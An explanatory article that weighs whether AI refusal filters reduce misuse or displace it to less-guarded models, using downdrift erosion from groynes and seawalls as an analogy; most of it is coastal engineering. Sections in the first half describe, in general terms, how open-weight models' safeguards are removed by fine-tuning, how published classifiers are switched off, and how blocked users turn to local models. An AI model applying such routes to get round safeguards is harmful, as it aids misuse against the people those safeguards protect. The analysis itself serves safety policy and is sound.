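# Do AI refusal filters stop misuse or move it to less-guarded models? The comparison with downdrift coastal erosion

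## What does the comparison between coastal erosion and AI refusals claim?

Downdrift erosion is the loss of beach beside a structure that protects a different stretch of beach. The structure is often a groyne, a barrier of rock, timber or concrete that runs out from the shore and traps sand moving along the coast. Some commentators on artificial intelligence say something similar happens when a company trains its AI model to refuse harmful requests, because people take those requests to another model. In both cases, the question is whether the protection reduces the total harm or only moves it elsewhere.

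When a groyne is built on a sandy shore where sand travels from west to east, sand piles up on the west, or updrift, side. On the east, or downdrift, side, waves keep removing sand while less arrives to replace it, so the beach retreats. Coastal Wiki's *Groynes as shore protection* explains that groynes "do not create sediment" but redistribute what is there. A science panel's 2026 draft, published by North Carolina's environment department (DEQ), extends the point to every structure that traps sand to limit erosion, and calls the extra erosion downdrift "inevitable".

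In one case from mid-October 2025, a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. The user's draft plan had six elements, including complaints to Japanese politicians from fake email accounts and accusations of far-right leanings. ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the user returned at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The report described what was clearly the same campaign, now under way, with five of the six elements intact. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag on X, Pixiv and Blogspot and concluded that it had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

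This resembles sand going missing on one side of a groyne while a beach retreats on the other, but the fit is loose. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI, that the campaign likely used Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI's own account links the user's wider programme to local copies of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, but it names no model that took over the planning ChatGPT had declined. Perhaps none did, since the user already had a draft and, according to another of the user's documents, 300 people were working on such operations in a single province. The campaign also reached almost nobody. Its YouTube videos drew single-digit views, and its most-viewed meme on Pixiv drew 108. The case therefore shows that the harmful project survived a refusal, but not whether another model took over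 ChatGPT's part or whether the refusal made the project less effective.

The comparison suggests judging a refusal by its effect across all the models a person could use, not only on the model that refused. Coastal Wiki similarly advises engineers to judge a groyne by its effect on the whole stretch of coast within which the sand circulates, including downdrift beaches. No published work appears to compare downdrift erosion with AI refusals. The analogy is a way of thinking about refusals, not an established theory, and findings about beaches are not evidence about people.

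### Sand on a shore, requests to a model

Longshore drift is the movement of sand along a shore, driven by waves that arrive at an angle. Each wave carries sand up the beach on a slant and then draws some of it back. The US Geological Survey's *Longshore current* describes the sand's path as a zigzag. The waves also set up a current along the shore, which carries more sand. A beach can keep its shape for years while sand passes through it, provided that as much arrives as leaves. A groyne reduces the amount of sand reaching the beach on its downdrift side, while the waves and current continue to carry sand away.

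An AI provider such as OpenAI runs its model on computers it controls and receives users' requests over the internet, so it can intervene at several points. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a plausible arrangement for a hypothetical developer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. A classifier, a separate program that sorts text into harmful and harmless, checks each request before the model receives it, and another checks the request and the answer together. Both block what they catch and log the incident. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and a human reviewer reports the worst cases to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return under a new name. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks,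 which are methods of getting a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, and updates the model and the classifiers against them every 24 hours.

A refusal filter makes the system decline or block a harmful request, through either training or a classifier. "Safeguards" is the broader term, covering refusal filters, monitoring, account bans and limits on access. The distinction matters for displacement because a ban acts on the person, while a filter acts only on the request. In the Takaichi case, the filter worked in mid-October, but the same person was still using ChatGPT two weeks later.

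### Why most safeguards stop at the download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it acquired in training, anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control. People who run their own copy have no account for the developer to suspend, the developer receives no logs, and no classifier screens their use unless they add one. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that identity checks, restrictions on inputs and outputs, and oversight of where a model runs all depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model, which the developer gives up by releasing the weights. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about access rules and content controls in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*.

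Developers can publish a classifier alongside the weights, which helps somewhat against accidents and unsophisticated users. More sophisticated users can switch it off, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls trivial. A developer who finds a flaw can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already on other people's machines.

Refusal training is the exception because it is stored in the model's parameters and so travels with the model. But users can continue training the model, a process called fine-tuning. A small number of harmful examples can undo the safety training, according to Tse and colleagues, and an attacker can prompt the model to write those examples instead of collecting them. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a test of 21 popular open-weight models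 in which researchers were able to tamper with every one despite its built-in protections.

Developers can act even earlier by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. This seems to be the most lasting measure, because users cannot recover knowledge that the model never had. They can still supply the missing information when they use the model, for instance by connecting it to a search tool, so filtering the data is not a complete defence either.

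Not every blocked user has an easy way around a refusal. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues (2026) expect that many users will lack the skill or incentive to strip a model's safeguards, and worry mainly about the highly motivated. The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and some expertise to run. But as Tse and colleagues note, a capable team can remove the safeguards once and post the altered model for ordinary users to download. That model is likely to be weaker than the best systems with safeguards, though the Singapore Consensus puts the lag at only several months.

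A blocked user also doesn't have to download anything, because providers that host their own models differ widely in how well they guard them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) warn that people whom one model stops "could potentially shop around". A less-guarded model is therefore any model, hosted or downloaded, that complies with requests another model refuses. An open-weight model that a company hosts behind its own filters and account rules may be better guarded than a proprietary one.

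### Three claims about displacement

Displacement is harm that occurs in another place or form because it was blocked in the first. The main difficulty is showing that the block caused the harm elsewhere. People who say that refusals merely displace misuse tend to conflate the claims that some misuse moves, that all of it moves, and that moving makes matters worse.

To see how they differ, suppose that one provider's model would help 100 fraudsters each take $1,000 from victims, for a total loss of $100,000. The provider adds a refusal filter that stops all 100 on its own model.

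| What the fraudsters do next | Total loss | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 succeed on another model, taking $1,000 each; 70 give up | $30,000 | Some misuse moved |
| All 100 succeed on another model, taking $1,000 each | $100,000 | All of it moved |
| 30 succeed on another model, taking $4,000 each; 70 give up | $120,000 | Moving made matters worse |

The last row is easy to overlook. A filter can discourage most of the people it blocks and still raise the total harm if the few who move to a less-guarded model do enough extra damage. Proof that some people moved is also not enough, on its own, to show whether the filter was worth having.

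The easiest of these claims to support is that some misuse moves. A handful of well-documented cases in which a person met a refusal and then carried out the same project with another model would be enough. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) describes operators who typically planned with ChatGPT and used other models for the execution, but they may have divided the work this way without any refusal. Better evidence comes from people explaining why they switched. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) found users of cybercrime forums complaining that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots had become scarce and short-lived. These users were shifting at least their effort to offline models, even though those were slower and generally far worse.

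To show that all misuse moves, a researcher would have to show that harm done through other tools rises by as much as harm done through the guarded model falls. The study would need to count harm rather than requests, because a request that another model answers may still lead to no harm. A researcher could count victims before and after a provider tightened its filters, whichever tool the offenders used. A steady total with a growing share from less-guarded models would support the claim, while a drop in the total would count against it. The result would be hard to interpret, because models also improve and gain users over the same months.

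Claims of this kind often rest on much weaker evidence. IBM's *Open source, open risks* states that the rise of open-source models "will render these guardrails obsolete anyway", which is an argument about what will become available. Tests that strip safeguards from open-weight models, and rankings that expose weak providers, are likewise evidence that a way round exists, but they don't measure how many people take it. For sand, showing that a route exists nearly settles whether it will be taken, because the waves carry the grains along. A person who meets a refusal can also give up or do the work by hand.

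The claim that displacement makes matters worse has a parallel in coastal erosion. The National Park Service's *Coastal Engineering* warns that hard structures may speed up erosion downdrift and so increase the need for more structures. At Bournemouth in southern England, builders extended a seawall eastwards in stages, and after each extension the beach eroded beyond the wall's new end. The town spent much of the twentieth century building and maintaining groynes to offset this erosion, according to SCOPAC, a body that studies that coastline.

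For AI, the evidence would have to show that people who move to another model do more damage than they would have done if the first model had helped them. Some might, because a downloaded model has no filter to stop their next request, and they can fine-tune it for the purpose and pass it on. Tse and colleagues write that developers of open-weight models also cannot watch how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse back to its source. But many offline models are weak, as the forum users' complaints suggest, and that would reduce the damage. Only a comparison of actual damage could settle which effect is larger.

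Losing sight of misuse also distorts the evidence on whether refusals stop it. OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead because the user returned to ChatGPT for help with the paperwork. If the user had moved everything to a local model, OpenAI would have seen nothing after its refusal in mid-October, and the case might well have been recorded as a success for the filter. Still, monitoring prevents harm only if someone acts in time on what it shows. OpenAI published its findings in February 2026, about four months after the campaign's first posts.

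## How do groynes and seawalls move erosion to neighbouring beaches?

A beach erodes when more sand leaves it than arrives. Coastal scientists track this with a sediment budget, which records the sand entering, leaving and stored in a stretch of coast. *Littoral Cells, Sand Budgets, and Beaches* (Patsch and Griggs, 2006) compares it to balancing a chequebook. The deposits are sand from rivers, eroding cliffs and the next beach updrift, and the withdrawals are sand that blows into dunes, falls into a submarine canyon or drifts on to the next beach. A budget usually covers a whole littoral cell, a stretch of coast where sand circulates and little is exchanged with neighbouring cells. In California, a cell typically begins at a rocky headland, and many end at a submarine canyon.

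Groynes and seawalls both reduce the sand that reaches the beach downdrift. A groyne traps sand already moving along the shore, while a seawall stops the land behind it from eroding and supplying new sand. A groyne eventually fills and lets sand past, but a seawall keeps cutting off that supply for as long as the land would otherwise have eroded.

### How waves move the shoreline

The amount of sand drifting past a point on the shore depends mainly on the size of the waves and the angle at which they break. Larson, Hanson and Kraus (1987), in *Analytical Solutions of the One-Line Model of Shoreline Change*, write the relation as

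Q = Q₀ sin 2α

Here Q is the volume of sand passing per year, α is the angle between the breaking wave crests and the shoreline, and Q₀ is the largest drift that waves of that size could produce. Waves that arrive head-on (α = 0) move no sand along the shore. The drift is greatest at 45 degrees and falls at larger angles.

A second equation expresses the fact that sand doesn't appear or vanish:

∂y/∂t = −(1/D) ∂Q/∂x

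Here y is the shoreline's position, measured seaward, x is distance along the shore in the direction of the drift, and t is time. D is the active depth, which *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part III)* (2002), from the US Army Corps of Engineers' coastal manual, defines as the vertical distance from the top of the beach down to the depth at which waves stop moving much sand. ∂Q/∂x is the rate at which the drift changes along the shore.

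If 100,000 cubic metres of sand enter a one-kilometre stretch of shore in a year and 110,000 leave, the stretch loses 10,000 cubic metres. With an active depth of 10 metres, that is 1,000 square metres of beach, so the shoreline retreats by an average of one metre. Even a large drift therefore causes erosion only if it increases along the shore, so that more sand leaves each stretch than enters it.

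A groyne blocks the sediment drifting along the shore, so the drift is zero right beside it on the downdrift side. Some way further along, the waves are carrying their full load of sediment again, having eroded the beach in between to get it.

*European Coasts*, an introductory survey for engineers, explains the benefit of groynes in the same terms. Its example is a shore that is eroding because longshore drift increases along it, so more sand leaves than enters. Groynes reduce the amount of sand leaving the protected stretch. If they reduce it to the amount entering, erosion there stops, but the next stretch suffers because it receives less sand.

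The two equations are linked, because the shoreline changes direction as it moves. Where the shore swings round to face the waves, α becomes smaller and the drift weakens. If α₀ is the angle of the waves to the original straight shore, then for small angles α is roughly α₀ − ∂y/∂x and sin 2α is roughly 2α. The drift becomes

Q ≈ 2Q₀ (α₀ − ∂y/∂x)

and putting this into the conservation equation gives

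∂y/∂t = ε ∂²y/∂x², with ε = 2Q₀/D

The French engineer Roger Pelnard-Considère presented this result at a conference in 1956, and it appeared in print in *Essai de théorie de l’évolution des formes de rivage* (1957). The equation has the same form as the one for heat spreading through a metal bar. A bulge in the shoreline flattens and widens as a hot spot would, and a hollow fills from its sides. The diffusivity ε sets the speed of these changes. It increases with wave size, because larger waves move more sand, and decreases with active depth, because more sand has to move before the shoreline shifts by a metre.

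### A groyne in its first year

For a straight beach with a net drift of 100,000 cubic metres a year, waves breaking at 0.1 radian (about 6 degrees) and an active depth of 10 metres, the small-angle formula gives Q₀ = 100,000 / 0.2 = 500,000 cubic metres a year. Then ε = 2 × 500,000 / 10 = 100,000 square metres a year.

Now build a groyne that stops all the drift. For the drift to be zero at the groyne, the shoreline there must turn until it lies parallel to the wave crests. Sand piles up in a wedge that is widest against the groyne, where the shoreline advances by

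y = 2α₀ √(εt/π)

This advance is about 36 metres after one year. It grows with the square root of time, so the second year adds only about 15 metres. In the first year, the trapped sand totals 100,000 cubic metres, a full year's drift, and forms 10,000 square metres of new beach.

On the downdrift side, the shoreline retreats as far as it advances at the same distance updrift. It retreats by about 36 metres next to the groyne, 6 metres at a distance of 500 metres, and less than half a metre at one kilometre. In this idealised case, the downdrift side loses 100,000 cubic metres in total, the same volume that the updrift side gains, so the groyne moves erosion without reducing it.

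The affected stretch keeps growing. According to Pelnard-Considère, the disturbance extends roughly 3.5 √(εt), whatever the length of the groyne or the angle of the waves. For the example beach, that is about 1.1 kilometres after one year and 3.5 kilometres after ten. His own example, with ten times the drift, gave about 5.5 kilometres after ten years. People may therefore lose land to a groyne that is well out of sight and was built years earlier.

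Pelnard-Considère compared his theory with a laboratory test in which waves struck a beach of pumice grains at 22 degrees. The calculated shorelines and the calculated amount of pumice passing the groyne's tip closely matched the measurements, though the shorelines differed right beside the groyne. But he had set ε from the test's own shoreline, measured shortly before the groyne filled, so the test is better evidence for the predicted shapes than for any forecast of how fast a real beach will change. The test also covered only the updrift side. The downdrift half of the theory rests on the conservation of sand and on the assumption that waves behave the same way on both sides of the groyne.

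That assumption fails close to the structure. A long groyne shelters the beach immediately behind it, where the waves are smaller and arrive from a different direction. Larson and colleagues warn that the simple solution overestimates erosion there. The small-angle approximation is less of a problem at 6 degrees, since they found it began to degrade the results at about 30 degrees.

The inputs are probably a larger source of error. Coastal Wiki calls longshore drift "notoriously difficult" to measure, and engineers often estimate it by adjusting a model until it reproduces observed shoreline changes. The figures for the example beach are exact only because they were calculated from invented round numbers.

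### What happens when the groyne is full

A groyne of length L fills when the shoreline beside it reaches the tip, which takes

t = πL² / (4εα₀²)

A 50-metre groyne on the example beach takes about two years to fill. Doubling a groyne's length quadruples the time it takes to fill, so a 100-metre one would take nearly eight years.

While a groyne is filling, the shoreline beside it lies parallel to the wave crests, so no sand drifts along it. Once the shoreline reaches the groyne's tip, it can advance no further there, but sand keeps arriving and settles further updrift. This lengthens the wedge of new beach and turns the shoreline back towards its original direction. Waves then strike it at an angle again, and drift resumes, carrying sand round the end of the groyne in a process called bypassing.

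Pelnard-Considère calculated that the flow of sand past a groyne's tip grows quickly at first, reaching about 30 per cent of the original drift once 1.25 times the filling time has passed since construction. It then grows more slowly, to half the original drift at twice the filling time, two-thirds at four times and about 70 per cent at five times. It approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, because the updrift beach never stops growing.

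Applied to the example beach, his theory gives these results for groynes of three lengths:

| Length of groyne | Time to fill | Share of the drift passing the tip after ten years | Sand trapped updrift in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 6 months | 86% | 280,000 m³ |
| 50 m | 2 years | 71% | 550,000 m³ |
| 100 m | 8 years | about 30% | 960,000 m³ |

Over those ten years the waves bring a million cubic metres of sand to the site. Although the 50-metre groyne has been full for eight of them, it has kept more than half of that sand from the beach downdrift. Calling it "full" is misleading because it still stops 29 per cent of the drift.

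On the downdrift side, bypassing slows the losses but does not reverse them. If the same equations hold on both sides, the retreat right beside the 50-metre groyne stops at about 50 metres, while the eroded stretch keeps getting longer. Larson and colleagues also solve a more favourable case, in which bypassing begins as soon as the groyne is built and soon reaches the full original rate. The hollow downdrift then fills with sand from either side of it, and the beach straightens. No extra sand has been added, however, so the original shortage is spread thinly along a longer shore.

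Many real groynes let some sand past from the start, whereas the theory assumes that a groyne stops all of it until it is full. Pelnard-Considère excluded very short groynes partly for this reason. In the simulations on Coastal Wiki, the surf zone is about 400 metres wide, so much of the drift on that coast would pass seaward of a 50-metre groyne from the first day. The same groyne can block most of the drift in calm weather, when waves break close to the beach, but little of it in a storm, when they break further out.

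Leaks, permeable structures and shifting wave directions also slow the filling. *Design of groins* notes that the updrift shoreline typically stops well short of the groyne's tip, and cites a groyne system whose compartments were still slowly filling after almost 30 years. The two-year figure for the example beach is therefore best treated as a minimum.

Other effects can add to the total erosion, so that the downdrift beach loses more sand than the updrift beach gains. A groyne that spans the surf zone deflects the whole longshore current out to sea in a strong jet, and some of the sand it carries settles too deep for ordinary waves to bring back. Where waves arrive at a very oblique angle, sand that gets round the tip may collect in an underwater shoal and not reach the downdrift shore for many years.

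Building more groynes protects a longer stretch of beach but increases erosion beyond it in the long run. Each gap between groynes must fill before much sand passes to the next. In Coastal Wiki's simulations, a single groyne and a row of three cause the same downdrift erosion at first. The erosion then eases sooner for the single groyne, while the row is still trapping sand in its two gaps.

### What a seawall withholds

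A seawall along the back of a beach can cause erosion on neighbouring beaches even if it doesn't block the drift. An eroding sandy cliff or dune supplies sand to the beach in front of it, and the drift carries that sand to other beaches. When a wall stops the cliff or dune from eroding, it also cuts off that supply.

Patsch and Griggs calculate how much sediment a cliff adds to the beach each year by multiplying its length, its height, its average yearly retreat and the share of its material that is coarse enough to stay on the beach. A cliff one kilometre long and 10 metres high that retreats one metre a year loses 10,000 cubic metres of material a year. If 30 per cent of that is sand, a wall along the cliff withholds 3,000 cubic metres of sand from the beach each year. The rest is silt and clay, which the sea would carry away anyway.

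The conservation equation can take in this supply through an extra term, q, for the sand that each metre of shore receives from the land:

∂y/∂t = (1/D) (q − ∂Q/∂x)

A groyne changes Q at one place, while a seawall sets q to zero along its whole length. For the example cliff, q was 3 cubic metres per metre of shore per year, so a one-kilometre seawall would cut the supply by 3,000 cubic metres a year. With an active depth of 10 metres, that would remove 300 square metres of beach a year somewhere in the cell. If the whole loss fell on one kilometre of neighbouring shore, that shore would retreat an extra 30 centimetres a year.

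The wall's shortfall is small beside the 100,000 cubic metres of sand the groyne trapped in its first year, but it doesn't shrink with time, and further walls add to it. How much it matters also depends on where the cell gets its sand. Patsch and Griggs estimate that cliffs supply less than 1 per cent of the sand in California's Santa Barbara cell, about 31 per cent in the Laguna cell and 60 per cent in the Mission Bay cell. The same wall could therefore have a negligible effect in Santa Barbara but cause a serious loss in Mission Bay. Where cliffs are an important source, the total loss can be large. *Coarse Sediment Yields from Seacliff Erosion in the Oceanside Littoral Cell* (Young, Raymond and colleagues, 2010) reports that development has largely eliminated about 40 per cent of the sea cliffs in that southern California cell as potential sources of sand.

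The beach in front of a seawall also narrows. On a natural eroding coast, the waterline and the foot of the cliff or dune retreat together, so the beach can keep its width as it moves inland. A seawall protects the land behind it and fixes the back of the beach in place, but the waterline keeps retreating. If it retreats one metre a year, a beach 30 metres wide will disappear in about 30 years, even if the wall has no effect on the waves.

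A wall may also make the beach in front of it erode faster, but this is less certain. *Human causes of coastal erosion* describes two ways this could happen. Waves that reach the wall release their energy at its foot and lower the sand there. After a storm, the beach also receives no fresh sand from the dune, because the dune is behind the wall. The article says that the answer varies from site to site and that field studies do not always find the second effect.

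Erosion may also increase at the ends of a wall. The unprotected shore on either side continues to retreat, so after some years the wall juts out from the coastline and acts like a groyne, trapping sand on one side and cutting off the supply to the other. Larson and colleagues solved the case of a very long wall whose beach has eroded back to it. If the waves cannot get behind the wall, the shore beyond its end erodes in the same shape as the shore downdrift of a groyne. If waves can bend round the end, they also erode the land behind the wall.

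Protecting a cliff can increase the total area of land lost. Authorities have often protected soft cliffs first because they erode dramatically, although these cliffs were the main source of sand for the sediment cell. *Human causes of coastal erosion* reports that the erosion then shifts to lower, less resistant parts of the coast, which lose more land each year than the cliffs did.

Groynes can withhold sand as well as trap it. If they stop erosion along their own frontage, that frontage no longer supplies sand to neighbouring beaches.

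### When little erosion moves

The equations also show that a structure should do its neighbours little harm on some coasts, such as those with weak net drift. Waves often come from different directions in different seasons, and net drift is the difference between the amounts of sand they carry each way. Patsch and Griggs give the example of a shore where 200,000 cubic yards move south each year and 50,000 north, for a net drift of 150,000 southward. If the two flows were equal, a groyne would collect a little sand on each side and neither neighbour would lose much. In a Coastal Wiki simulation of a long groyne at a point with no net drift, nearby erosion was only slightly worse than without the groyne. But longshore drift is probably not the main cause of erosion on such a coast, so the groyne may not do much good either.

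Short groynes trap less sand than long ones, as the table shows, and a groyne that crosses only part of the surf zone lets some sand past from the start. But even a single short groyne caused extensive downdrift erosion in Coastal Wiki's simulation of a coast with a steady net drift, though the erosion slowed over time.

Engineers can also fill a groyne with imported sand when they build it, so that it takes less from the drift. *CETN-III-10* (1981), a technical note from the US Army Corps of Engineers, warns that groynes which fill only with trapped sand are likely to increase erosion downdrift. It recommends importing sand unless the downdrift shore can be sacrificed. The later *EM 1110-2-1100 (Part V)* includes imported fill among its basic design rules. The 50-metre groyne on the example beach would need about 200,000 cubic metres of imported sand, the amount it would otherwise trap before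 filling.

But adding sand at the start solves only part of the problem. In a Coastal Wiki simulation of three short groynes, filling the gaps with sand in advance prevented the early erosion between them but only slightly reduced erosion beyond the last groyne. This is probably because sand still collected updrift of the first groyne, where none had been placed. Restoring the full drift at once would require moving the updrift shoreline seaward for kilometres, not just filling the corner beside the structure.

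A groyne's effect also depends on what lies downdrift. Near the end of a littoral cell, much of the passing sand may be about to fall into a submarine canyon, where it is permanently lost to beaches. A groyne just before the canyon mainly reduces the amount of sand that falls in, rather than the amount that reaches another beach.

How much sand a seawall withholds from neighbouring beaches depends mainly on what the land behind it is made of. Cliffs of shale or mudstone break down into particles too fine to stay on a beach, so a wall in front of them withholds almost no beach sand. The size of the finest grains that stay depends on the waves. Patsch and Griggs report that little sand finer than about 0.18 millimetres remains on the beaches of northern Santa Cruz County, which is exposed, while the limit is around 0.125 millimetres in the more sheltered waters of southern California. The same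 fine sandstone could therefore supply useful beach sand on a sheltered coast but very little on an exposed one.

A seawall also moves little erosion to neighbouring beaches if the coast was eroding little before it was built. Some towns on growing coasts build seawalls to stop storm flooding rather than shoreline retreat. A wide beach usually lies between such a wall and the sea, and the land behind the wall was not supplying sand before, so the wall has a negligible effect on the beach.

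## How large is the measured effect, and how do coastal managers limit it?

On real coasts, the extra erosion beside a structure ranges from too little to detect to several metres a year, and it can reach more than ten kilometres along the shore. These figures are rougher than those for the invented beach. People mostly defend coasts that are already eroding, so researchers have to estimate how far the neighbouring shore would have retreated anyway and subtract that from the retreat they observe.

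Three studies draw on unusually long records. Brown, Barton and Nicholls examined soft cliffs at Holderness, on England's east coast, and Christchurch Bay, on its south coast, in *The Influence of Groyne Fields and Other Hard Defences on the Shoreline*. Nersesian, Kraus and Carson (1992) analysed 29 years of surveys around a row of groynes in *Functioning of Groins at Westhampton Beach, Long Island, New York*. Rosati and Ebersole studied Assateague Island in *Littoral Impact of Ocean City Inlet, Maryland, USA*. The island lies downdrift of an inlet held open by jetties, which are long walls that run out to sea on either side of a channel. The table gives one case from each study.

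| Place | Structure | Retreat before | Retreat after | Reach of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mappleton, Holderness | 450 m of rock groynes, about 1991 | 2 m a year | 4.7 m a year | 3.9 to 4.4 km |
| Westhampton Beach | 15 groynes, 1965–70 | up to 1.9 m a year (1962–75) | 6.5 m a year (1975–89) | not estimated |
| Assateague Island | jetties, 1933–35 | 1.5 m a year (1850–1933) | 2.9 m a year (1933–96) | 8 to 13 km by one method, over 14 km by another |

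### Extra erosion on the English cliffs

Brown and colleagues traced the cliff top on old maps, aerial photographs and field surveys. For each site they calculated the rate of retreat before construction, generally over 30 to 50 years, and projected it forward. They counted extra erosion only where the actual retreat exceeded this projection by more than the mapping error. The long baseline matters at Holderness because slow and fast retreat alternate there over about two decades, so a ten-year record can easily mislead.

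Cliff retreat sped up downdrift in seven of the nine cases, by an average of 60 per cent at Holderness and 320 per cent in Christchurch Bay. The Christchurch Bay figure is so large partly because the cliffs there generally retreat more slowly to begin with. The extra retreat ranged from 15 ± 13 metres over at least 27 years at Barmston to 88 ± 42 metres over 99 years at Hornsea.

Brown and colleagues detected no increase in the other two cases, but this does not rule one out. Their estimate for Highcliffe was 17 metres of extra retreat, give or take 29. At Hornsea, where they also studied a later extension of the defences, a century of earlier works had probably already starved the beach of sand, so there was little left for the extension to block.

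A step still formed in the coastline at both sites. A defended cliff stays in place while the undefended cliff beside it keeps retreating. At one metre a year, the undefended cliff will be 30 metres further back after 30 years, even if the defences did it no harm. Anyone looking at the step would probably blame the groynes. People could make the same mistake with AI, because misuse of less-guarded models might have grown even without refusals elsewhere.

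The nine cases cannot show how often defences speed up erosion on neighbouring coasts, because all nine come from a set of 95 places where the shoreline beside the defences had already shifted.

The rates in the table come from a dispute at Mappleton, where the owners of a farm 1.2 kilometres downdrift sought compensation. Their claim relied on six years of fast retreat, but longer records suggest that a periodic cycle of landslides caused part of it. The claim failed in 1999, and the owners received nothing. Using measurements up to 2005, Brown and colleagues estimated 25 metres (±12) of extra retreat in a zone that extends well past the farm. That is a little under two metres a year, whereas the disputed figures imply 2.7. The owners' loss was probably real but smaller than it first appeared.

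### Westhampton and Assateague

After several destructive storms, the plan for Westhampton called for a rebuilt dune, a wide beach of imported sand and up to 23 groynes. Builders completed 15, each 146 metres long, across 5.6 kilometres of shore. The first ten gaps got no imported sand because of local money problems, and political decisions stopped the last stage. The groynes had to trap sand from a drift of roughly 300,000 cubic metres a year, and some gaps were still filling after 26 years. By 1991 the groynes had trapped 1.8 million cubic metres of sand above sea level. The homes behind them gained high dunes and a wide beach, while the shore to the west retreated.

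A 1992 storm cut two inlets through the island west of the last groyne and destroyed many homes, according to *A Case Study in the Effects of Coastal Engineering Structures and Beach*. Years of litigation among homeowners and three levels of government led to a settlement in 1994.

The before-and-after comparison at Westhampton is cruder than the English one. Nersesian and colleagues did not subtract a natural trend, and their "before" period runs until 1975, five years after the last groyne was built, so it may include some of the groynes' effect. If it does, the threefold increase is an underestimate. But storms also broke through this island in 1938, 1958 and 1962, before there were any groynes, so we cannot attribute the 1992 breach entirely to them.

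Accounts also differ on what went wrong. Nersesian and colleagues, who worked for the US Army Corps of Engineers, blame the decision to stop halfway rather than the engineering. MiraCosta College's *Geology of the New York City Region* says the groynes were too long and too close together. Both explanations are plausible, since shorter groynes and imported fill would each have left more sand in the drift.

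A hurricane opened the inlet at Ocean City in August 1933, and construction of the jetties began the next month. Rosati and Ebersole compared the shoreline's movement before and after 1933, removing the effect of sand that engineers had since added. They found that average retreat nearly doubled along 14.2 kilometres of Assateague.

However, their figures cannot separate the jetties' effect from other causes. Groynes had stood on Fenwick Island, the updrift side, since 1922, and an inlet causes erosion even without jetties. A technical note from ERDC, the Army Corps' research centre, reports that natural inlets can affect the shore for 30 to 40 kilometres downdrift. Still, the jetties probably caused much of the erosion, because they kept the inlet open. Another inlet had broken through Assateague in 1920, and a storm closed it eight years later.

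At Ocean City, the downdrift island lost at least three times as much sand as the updrift island gained, whereas the gain and loss on the two sides of the idealised groyne are equal. Compared with the earlier trends, Fenwick Island, on the updrift side, gained between 1.6 and 3 million cubic metres by 1996, while Assateague, on the downdrift side, lost about 10 million. Most of the missing sand settled in a shoal off the inlet's mouth, where it did not widen any beach.

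The eroding stretch also lengthened downdrift over time, at an uneven rate, in Galgano's (2013) comparison of six inlets on the north-eastern coast of the United States. This fits the general pattern in Pelnard-Considère's theory, though a tidal inlet is a more complicated obstacle than a groyne.

### The dispute over seawalls

Coastal researchers agree less about seawalls than about groynes. *Canons of Coastal Engineering in the United Kingdom* (Williams, Giardino and Pranzini, 2016) reports general agreement that an eroding beach in front of a wall will eventually disappear, because the wall keeps it from moving inland.

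Walls also keep sand from reaching the beach, but the amount is uncertain. Runyon and Griggs estimated in 2003 that walls and similar armour reduce California's annual supply of sediment by about 20 per cent. Later work by Kinsman and Griggs suggested that removing walls would not significantly change the normal sand budget.

The main dispute is whether a wall makes the beach in front of it erode faster. Kraus and McDougal reviewed the research in 1996 and concluded that many statements on the subject were conjecture based on limited observations. A year later, Basco and colleagues reported that beaches in front of walls lost sand no faster than other beaches, although they lost more in winter and regained more in summer. Other researchers found that beaches with walls recover after storms, but later than natural beaches.

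Bernatchez and Fraser reached a very different conclusion in 2012 on Canada's Gulf of St Lawrence, where the shoreline retreated three to five times faster around structures after construction. The results conflict less than they seem to, because Basco's group measured the volume of sand in front of walls, while the Canadian figure covers retreat around the structures, which could include erosion at their ends and the loss of sand from the land behind. People also tend to build walls where erosion is getting worse, so some of the faster retreat might have happened anyway.

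Romine and Fletcher found in 2012 that armouring an eroding coast can destroy its beach, but this can happen without faster erosion. Williams and colleagues point out that a seawall protects the shore but not the beach. The evidence that seawalls destroy beaches on eroding coasts is strong, but the evidence that they speed up erosion directly in front of them is mixed.

### When each town defends itself

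Field studies usually cover one structure or one town. To see what happens when several towns act separately, researchers use computer models that track sand along tens or hundreds of kilometres of coast.

Slott (2008), in *Numerical Modeling of Coastline Evolution in an Era of Global Change*, modelled two towns on a straight shore eroding by one metre a year. Each town nourished its beach, which means adding sand from elsewhere to widen it, whenever the gain to its own property values exceeded the cost, without considering the other town.

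Both towns benefited from being neighbours. When they were 10 kilometres apart, on a coast where waves quickly smooth out bulges, they spent about 25 per cent less on sand than they would have alone. At 5 kilometres the savings were 27 per cent for the richer town and 32 per cent for the poorer one, and at 30 kilometres they fell to about 4 per cent. The undefended land between them benefited most, retreating 17 metres in 200 years, compared with 200 metres if nobody had added sand.

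Imported sand accounts for only part of this gain. A town that holds its shoreline in place also changes the angle of the shore beside it. On the updrift side, the new angle slows the drift and leaves more of the passing sand on the beach, so a neighbour there can gain from a nourishment project without receiving any of its sand.

In Slott's simulation of a coast of capes and bays, modelled on the Carolinas, nourishing one beach could instead harm its neighbours. Nourishment near the tip of a cape left the adjacent beach about 50 metres further inland after 200 years than it would otherwise have been. With stronger winter storms, the difference reached 500 metres in places. Much of that shore grew seaward in the simulation without nourishment, so part of the difference was lost growth rather than erosion.

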